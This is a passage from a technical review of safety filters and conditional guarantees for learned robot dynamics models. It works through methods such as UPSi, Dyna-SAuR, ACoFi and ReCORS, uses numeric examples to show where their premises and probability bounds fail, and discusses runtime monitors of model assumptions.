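A pair belongs to the set if the average of this ratio over all dimensions is at least a chosen level ξ. High certainty does not imply a small error. For example, the certainty is 0.8 both when a = 0.04 and e = 0.01 and when a = 4 and e = 1, although the networks disagree much more in the second case.

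Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains all reachable states, assuming that the model's average prediction is correct throughout the certain set and that the model never underestimates the noise. The first assumption replaces the error bound ε. Agreement among the networks cannot establish that the average prediction is correct, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

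The formula for keeping the tube inside the certain set can also fail when ℓ, the limit on how fast certainty can change, is below 1. It only requires the set to contain a ball whose radius is ℓ times the tube's radius, and this ball is then smaller than the tube. Suppose the certain set is [−2, 2], ℓ is 0.5 and the tube has radius 0.4. A planned state at 1.8 passes because the ball extends only to 2.0, but the tube extends to 2.2. A correct test would require the certainty at the planned pair to be at least ξ plus ℓ times the tube's radius.

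The experiments use a simpler version that sets ℓ to zero, so it checks the certainty of the planned pairs but not of the tube around them. This version also makes the constraints soft, so the filter penalizes unfamiliar pairs instead of forbidding them. The authors state that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

The UPSi paper measured constraint violations during training on a simulated pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a drone with 12 state variables, with eight runs per task. UPSi had fewer violations than an earlier filter that also plans with an ensemble of networks but has no certainty constraint, and the controllers performed about equally well. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone. The paper suggests that the missing constraint is the likely reason, since a planner can exploit model errors in more ways when there are more dimensions.

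### Learning a filter that treats uncertainty like a fall

Dyna-SAuR, a filter by Eisele and colleagues, uses a network that learns in advance which actions to permit, rather than planning ahead while the robot runs. Training penalizes leaving the region where the model is certain as heavily as a physical failure. It does not penalize rollouts that stop because small uncertainties have accumulated over many steps, since the last state may still be safe and familiar.

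In each state, the network defines a plane through the space of actions and permits only the actions on one side of it. If the robot has a single action between −1 and 1, for example, the network might permit only actions of at least 0.5. A proposed action of 0.2 becomes 0.5, while 0.8 passes unchanged. An extra term in the training objective favours planes that permit as many actions as possible.

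The plane always passes through the interior of the action space, so the network always permits some action, even in a state where every action is unsafe. Unlike the version of UNISafe that can halt, the network cannot signal that no action is acceptable.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a simulated cart with a pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables, again without images. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and counted every failure during training. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other learning methods, and on the cart it failed at most once per seed. A method without a safety mechanism achieved better control performance on both tasks.

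The very large difference in failures doesn't show how much the treatment of uncertainty contributed. Two of the three other methods learn about safety from failures in the real environment, while Dyna-SAuR trains its filter inside a model. The third uses a model but is not designed to avoid failures. The tests of Dyna-SAuR's individual parts changed the filter's representation, the term that favours permitting more actions and the choice of starting states, but kept the certainty condition.

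Collecting data under the filter enlarged the region of low uncertainty. On the cart, the initial recordings were far from the goal, and the region grew until the controller could reach the goal. The region grew less on the walker, where performance stagnated, and the paper lists the difficulty of expanding the region efficiently in high-dimensional spaces as a limitation.

### Widening the margin after a mistake

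Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, argue that UNISafe can be too conservative because it keeps a robot out of unfamiliar regions that are safe. Their method, ACoFi, uses a value function trained without any measure of uncertainty and requires a larger safety margin when that function has recently overestimated safety. It does not forbid or penalize unfamiliar regions.

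Before each action, the value function predicts how safe the action is. After the next image arrives, ACoFi computes an updated value and records how much too high the prediction was. It sets the required margin to a quantile of these errors. The fallback controller takes over if the predicted value of the next proposed action does not exceed a basic threshold by this margin.

A variable αₜ determines which quantile ACoFi uses. It changes according to

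αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. In the car experiment, α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05. Each excessive error therefore lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and each acceptable one raises it by 0.01. If αₜ starts at 0.2, five excessive errors in a row reduce it to zero, and the fallback controller then takes over whatever action the task controller proposes.

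In the long run, the error exceeds the margin in a fraction α of all steps. If αₜ starts at 0.2, the fraction over 1,000 steps differs from 0.2 by at most 0.017. This also limits how often an action the filter accepts can lead to a state whose learned value is below the threshold. The paper calls this a soft guarantee because it allows such violations in up to a fifth of the steps and does not restrict when they occur.

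ACoFi was tested on a simulated car with randomly disturbed speed and steering, and on a harder driving task with fixed and movable obstacles. Both tasks used images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps on the harder task. A violation is a step at which the learned value is too low.

| Filter | Violations per run | Steps under the fallback controller | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
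| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

ACoFi had far fewer violations than the fixed threshold and used the fallback controller about as often. With either filter, the car failed to reach most of the goals it reached without one. On the simpler car task with disturbed speed and steering, average violations fell from 3.4 to 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, and every car still reached its goal five times.

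The ACoFi experiments use the learned value function, rather than collisions, to determine what counts as a violation. The same function determines when the filter intervenes, so an error in it can affect both the filter and its score. The experiments do not compare ACoFi with UNISafe, so they do not show whether wider margins work better than treating unfamiliar transitions as failures.

ACoFi can respond only to errors it observes, and only after the action. If the car enters an unrecorded hazard and the learned value is high both before and after, the recorded error is zero and the margin does not widen.

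## What the conditional guarantee promises

Experiments with learned filters show how often particular robots failed under test. Where the induction applies, it gives something else, a conditional guarantee: a proved statement about the plant that holds only if its premises are true. In full, it is this:

*If the plant starts in the certified set, f and g differ by at most ε everywhere in D, the controller and the state measurement work as modelled, and the plant has not changed since engineers recorded the data, then for the stated horizon the plant stays in D, avoids the unsafe set A and, where the proof covers a target, reaches it.*

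The certified set contains the starting states for which the calculation succeeded, such as X₀ for a finite run or S for an invariant set. If the claim ends at an exit step, the plant is proven to stay in D only through the previous step. The guarantee covers only the hazards listed in A, so it does not protect a robot from an unlisted obstacle, such as a ladder left in the corridor.

If a premise is false, the proof no longer gives any reason to think that the plant won't crash, though it doesn't follow that the plant will.

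### What would falsify each premise

In the earlier scalar system, g(x) = 0.8x, D = [−2, 2] and ε = 0.3, and here the certified set is all of D. The plant stays in D as long as the error is at most 0.4, so an error bound of 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.1.

A plant that starts at 2.1 is outside D, so nothing limits its next state and the guarantee does not hold from step 0 onward. This can go unnoticed if a sensor reads 1.9 and is wrong by 0.2. The engineer should therefore accept a starting state only if every state consistent with the reading is in the certified set.

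**The error bound.** A single state in D with a larger error falsifies this premise, but the consequences depend on where that state is. If the error reaches 0.5 only near x = 0, the plant moves to about 0.5, well inside D. If it reaches 0.5 at x = 1.9, the plant can move to 2.02, outside D, where its motion has no bound. Reporting the largest ε for which the proof succeeds, here 0.4, next to the estimate of 0.3 shows how much too low the estimate can be before the proof fails.

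**The controller and the measurement.** Suppose the model comes from g(x, u) = 1.2x + u with the controller u = −0.4x. If the sensor reads x + e, the controller outputs −0.4(x + e) and the next state shifts by −0.4e. A sensor error of up to 0.25 adds at most 0.1 to the model error, so the proof still holds if the data cover the altered actions. A larger sensor error invalidates the proof, and a command that arrives one step late can too. Seo and colleagues similarly assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while their camera-based filter is operating.

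**The unchanged plant.** The error bound limits the difference between g and the plant that produced the recordings. If wear changes the factor 0.8 to 0.9, the error at x = 2 can grow from 0.3 to 0.5, and the plant can leave D. This also violates the error bound, but it needs a separate premise because the old recordings still satisfy the old ε, so only new measurements can reveal the change.

### Four kinds of certificate

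Two certificates with the same sets and horizon can establish very different things about the plant, depending on what supports the error bound.

| Certificate | Support for the error bound | What it says about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | None | Nothing without further evidence |
| ε proved | A derivation from stated assumptions about f | The full conclusion in every run, if those assumptions and the other premises hold |
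| ε statistical | Random samples of the plant's behaviour | The conclusion with a stated probability, if the sampling assumptions and the other premises hold |
| Detector threshold only | A score that marks unfamiliar inputs | No limit on its motion |

Li and colleagues computed a control-invariant set for a lane-keeping network, but they did not bound the network's error, so the set is a certificate only for the nominal model.

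To prove ε, the engineer needs both recordings and an assumption about f between the recordings, such as a limit on how steeply the error can change. Huang and colleagues showed that recordings alone are not enough, using two plants that agree on every recording. If the assumption is wrong, the certificate guarantees no more than one for the nominal model.

A detector threshold also does not bound the model's prediction error. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model can mispredict a transition that the detector counts as familiar. They describe their statistical assurance as covering only the detection of unfamiliar transitions, and leave assurance for the whole filter to future work.

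### Where the probability sits

A statement that holds "with probability 0.93" can mean several things, depending on what is random.

In Knuth and colleagues' analysis, the randomness comes from a single draw of data. All three of their Lipschitz estimates are high enough with probability 0.927 if the estimates are independent, and at least 0.925 if they are not. If all three are high enough, the guarantee holds at every step of every run, which is why the paper calls it stronger than a per-trajectory guarantee.

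If they are wrong, they are wrong for every run too. When 1,000 drones use the same model and bound, the remaining 7.3 percent is the chance that the whole fleet has no valid guarantee, and adding more drones does not reduce that chance.

The figure of 0.927 is also only asymptotic, because the theorem behind it holds as the batches of samples grow without limit, and real batches are finite. Passing the goodness-of-fit test doesn't prove that the distribution is right, and if the error changes steeply only in a small region of D, the samples may miss that region.

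Now suppose instead that the error exceeds its bound with probability 1 percent at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that the bound holds for 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Without independence, the engineer can only add the chances of failure at each step, which gives an upper bound of 100 percent and so guarantees nothing. With this method, a 99 percent guarantee over 100 steps requires the chance of failure at each step to be at most 0.01 percent.

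### A probability over models

With Bayesian neural networks, the probability is instead over the network's weights. Training gives a posterior, which is a distribution over the weights given the data. Lechner and colleagues used such a network as the controller of a known plant. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues use one as the model of the plant and calculate the probability that it reaches a goal within N steps while staying in a safe set.

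The method works backwards from the last step, where the value is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At each earlier step, the value is 1 in the goal, 0 at forbidden states and otherwise the expected value at the next state. This expectation has no exact formula for a Bayesian network, so the method divides the state space into cells and calculates a lower bound for each. It can also choose the actions that make this bound as high as possible. On the hardest benchmark tested, policies chosen this way were certified for more than four times as many states as policies learned purely from data, and their average guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely was more than three times as high.

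These are probabilities under the model. The paper notes that its results hold for one specific posterior, which depends on the approximation used in training, so two approximations fitted to the same recordings can give different certificates. An earlier version of the paper, *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), likewise bounds the behaviour of "trajectories of the BNN model". To apply these probabilities to the plant, an engineer would have to assume that the posterior describes the plant correctly.

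Even a correct posterior would not be enough, because the calculation draws new weights at every step, while a real plant stays the same. Suppose the posterior gives equal probability to two plants, f(x) = 0.8x + 0.5 and f(x) = 0.8x − 0.5, and the state starts at 0. Either plant leaves D = [−2, 2] at step 8. With new draws at every step, the offsets mostly cancel, and the state leaves at step 8 only if all eight draws pick the same plant, which has probability 1/128. The calculation therefore gives a 99.2 percent chance of staying in D through step 8, although the real plant is certain to leave.

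Redrawing the plant at every step can also make the result too pessimistic. Suppose one of 100 equally likely plants leaves D in one step and the other 99 never leave. A plant drawn once and kept fixed stays in D for 100 steps with probability 0.99. Redrawing at every step lowers that probability to 0.37.

### Calibration on whole runs

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, obtain a statistical claim about the plant itself. Their method, ReCORS, trains a controller together with a network that predicts the next state. Verification then has three steps:

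1. Run the controller on the plant from 1,000 random starts. Compare the state at each step t with the state that the network predicted from the start alone, and set a radius ηₜ to a high quantile of these errors.
2. Draw 2,000 new starts from the same distribution and predict a run from each.
3. Surround every predicted state with a region of radius ηₜ, and count the starts whose regions all miss the unsafe set.

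The method measures the error t steps ahead, so ηₜ already includes accumulated errors and any excursions into regions with little recorded data. It therefore needs neither a support set nor the induction. Instead of D, it requires later runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

Ma and colleagues allow 10 percent of runs to leave their regions at some step. One way is to divide the 10 percent equally among the K steps. With 1,000 calibration runs and K = 100, the radius ηₜ must then be the largest error recorded at step t, and for K above 100 no finite radius is enough. Another way is to score each run by its largest weighted error. They use 100 of the calibration runs to choose the weights and the other 900 to set the threshold. The two methods gave almost the same result in most of their tasks.

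Let v be the share of the N new starts that pass, α the permitted share of runs outside their regions, and 1 − δ the confidence in the sampled share. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the probability of a safe run is at least

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)(1 − δ).

The paper uses N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which makes the square-root term 0.030. Even if every start passes, the certified probability is only 0.829.

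The theorem assumes that the regions are reliable for every fixed start, but calibration shows this only on average over starts. Suppose that 40 percent of starts pass, that the 10 percent of runs outside their regions all begin at these starts and end in failure, and that every other start also fails. The true probability of safety is 0.30, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.316. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α, and stating the confidence separately, fixes this error. If v is the share of sampled starts that pass, then with 95 percent confidence in that share, the probability of safety is at least v − 0.13, apart from a variation of about one percentage point between calibration sets. When all sampled starts pass, this bound is 0.87, which is higher than the published figure, but it is lower than the published figure when v is below about 0.72.

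The calibration is valid only for the controller used to collect the calibration runs. Suppose that controller drives a cart slowly, with prediction errors of at most 0.05, and a new one drives it fast, with errors of 0.5. Every new run can then leave its regions, although the network is the same. A weaker guarantee remains if the change is limited. For example, if the real and predicted runs stay the same from 95 percent of starts, at least 85 percent of runs remain in their regions, instead of at least 90 percent. Ma and colleagues collect new runs with the latest controller in every round of training, but they do not test a controller that changes after the final calibration.

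A safety filter that overrides actions also changes the controller, so the engineer must do the calibration runs with the filter on. On a physical machine, that means carrying out all 1,000 runs before obtaining a certificate. The adaptive margin of Huriot and colleagues needs no calibration runs, but it does not give the probability that a whole run is safe.

In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, ReCORS guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). None of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In two drone tasks, two of those methods had similarly long guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place. A certificate that covers only the avoid condition doesn't distinguish such a drone from one that completes its task. The guarantee also requires exact knowledge of the state, which the paper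 names as its most important open problem.

### False alarms and missed states

The conformal threshold in UNISafe limits only false alarms on familiar transitions, so even a useless detector can satisfy the guarantee. If the disagreement score were replaced with a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.95 would pass 95 percent of familiar transitions, as the guarantee requires, but also 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. To limit the share of missed unfamiliar transitions, the researchers would need representative examples of them or a proof that the score rises outside D.

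The paper also argues that a transition above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD" (out of distribution), because such scores are rare on familiar data. The reliability of that classification depends on how common unfamiliar transitions are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transitions are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80 of them. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent on the other 9,900 produces 495 false alarms, so only 14 percent of alarms are correct.

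### Checking the model while the plant runs

Some premises can be checked during operation. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) first prove that a model of the controller and plant is safe, then use a theorem prover to derive a condition on the measured states and chosen actions. If a run satisfies the condition, the safety proof applies to it. Otherwise, the system switches to a fallback action.

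Their example is a water tank whose level x must never exceed m. The controller chooses the inflow at least once every T seconds, so the model permits an inflow of at most (m − x)/T. With m = 10, x = 9 and T = 2, the limit is 0.5 per second, and a monitor can reject a choice of 0.6 before the valve moves. After one second at 0.5, the level should be 9.5. A reading of 9.8 does not fit the model, perhaps because water is also entering from somewhere else.

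For a learned model, the corresponding test after each step is whether

‖xₜ₊₁ − g(xₜ, uₜ)‖ ≤ ε.

The induction uses the error bound only at the pairs that the plant visits. If the test has passed at every step so far and the measurements are exact, a plant that started in the certified set is still inside it, even if the bound is false elsewhere in D. Whether the plant stays inside after the next step depends on an error that nobody has measured yet.

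The amount of warning the test gives depends on how the error grows. If the plant is f(x) = 0.8x + 0.5, starts at 0, and ε is 0.3, it fails the test on its first step. It is then at 0.5 and would take another seven steps to leave D. If the error is small up to 1.9 and then suddenly large, the plant may jump from 1.9 to 2.6, and the first alarm comes when it is already outside D.

Sensor errors make some results inconclusive. If g(x, u) = 1.2x + u and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.05, the measured difference can be off by up to 0.05 + 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. A difference above 0.41 proves that the error bound is false at that pair, and one below 0.19 proves that it holds there. A difference between 0.19 and 0.41 doesn't settle whether the bound holds.

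### Combining several monitors

A monitor often cannot observe a premise directly and can only estimate how likely it is to hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combine such estimates. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions about its initial state, dynamics and sensors. They then build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on labelled examples of the assumption holding and failing. UNISafe's calibration lacks such examples, but even with them, later violations may not resemble the ones used for calibration.

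If a proof of safety requires two assumptions, the simplest way to combine the two confidences is to multiply them. The assumptions together imply safety, so safety is at least as likely as both assumptions holding. The product therefore overstates the chance of safety by no more than it overstates the chance that both assumptions hold.

That overstatement can still be large. Even for two perfectly calibrated monitors, the paper's bound on it is 0.25, so a combined confidence of 0.5 may correspond to a true probability of 0.25. If each monitor may be wrong by 0.05, the bound rises to 0.30. These results also require independence conditions, which matter especially when only one of two redundant sensors needs to work. If two cameras each work with probability 0.9 and fail independently, the probability that at least one works is 0.99, but it is only 0.9 if they always fail together, for example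 because the same fog blinds both.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The table gives the average gap between the stated confidence and the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second assumption alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
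| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | 0.079 |

Multiplication roughly halved the error for the car, but for the underwater vehicle the error was almost the same as with the better single monitor. Logistic regression did better there, but it needs data that record both monitors and both assumptions together. A gap of about 0.1 is acceptable for deciding when to ask a human for help, but far too large for the estimate to replace a premise in a proof.

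### Alarms outside the data

If an alarm sounds only after the plant has left D, the proof no longer applies, because the error bound does not cover any action taken there, including the fallback. The controller may still return the plant to safety, but this cannot be guaranteed using g.

Even an alarm at the edge of D can be too late, because the plant may already have left the largest control-invariant set. The filter therefore has to intervene before a proposed action can take the plant out of that set. In the earlier example with x′ = 1.2x + u + w, |u| ≤ 0.3 and |w| ≤ 0.1, the set is [−1, 1]. At x = 0.9, the action u = 0 could move the state to 1.18, outside the set, so the filter rejects it. The action u = −0.3 leads to a state between 0.68 and 0.88, where another safe action is available.

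A fallback that has to work outside D must rely on information that does not come from the learned model. Suppose a trolley never exceeds 2 metres per second and has a mechanical brake that slows it by at least 4 metres per second squared. It stops within 0.5 metres, plus 0.2 metres if the brake takes 0.1 seconds to engage. An alarm raised outside D is then early enough if every obstacle is more than 0.7 metres away. The assumed deceleration is a bound on the plant's behaviour outside the data, and the engineer has to justify it separately, for instance by testing the brake on every kind of floor.

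Mitsch and Platzer reach the same conclusion for ModelPlex. Its fallback is provably safe only if the plant's deviation from the model is bounded. Without such a bound, the monitor still detects deviations at measurement times, but the fallback action is only a best effort.

### Moving the problem into ε

One can object that this still leaves the difficulty of justifying ε. Given a bound that holds on all of D, the induction takes only a few lines. But the bound is a claim about f at infinitely many unmeasured points, and the recordings may not show that it is wrong. Huang and colleagues found this when they gave their program a Lipschitz bound that was far too small.

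The remaining assumption is explicit and much easier to test than safety as a whole. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) takes this approach with physical models that engineers write by hand. It generates verified controller programs whose safety depends on whether the model is faithful to the physical environment, and verified monitors check this while the machine runs. With a learned model, an engineer can bring the plant to any reachable pair in D and measure the next state, and a single result can refute the error bound ε. Testing a certificate that relies on g outside D would mean running the plant where there are no data, perhaps because it is unsafe to operate there.

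I find the answer convincing as far as refutation goes, but tests can't establish the bound.

If 3,000 independent test transitions, drawn from the same distribution as normal operation, contain no violation, we can be 95 percent confident that violations occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of steps. But at a rate of 0.1 percent, a run of 1,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of containing no violation. A guarantee for all time therefore needs a physical reason why the error cannot change abruptly between the tested points. An engineer may be able to give such a reason for a robot arm with known masses and motor torques, but probably not for a tyre that may start to slide.
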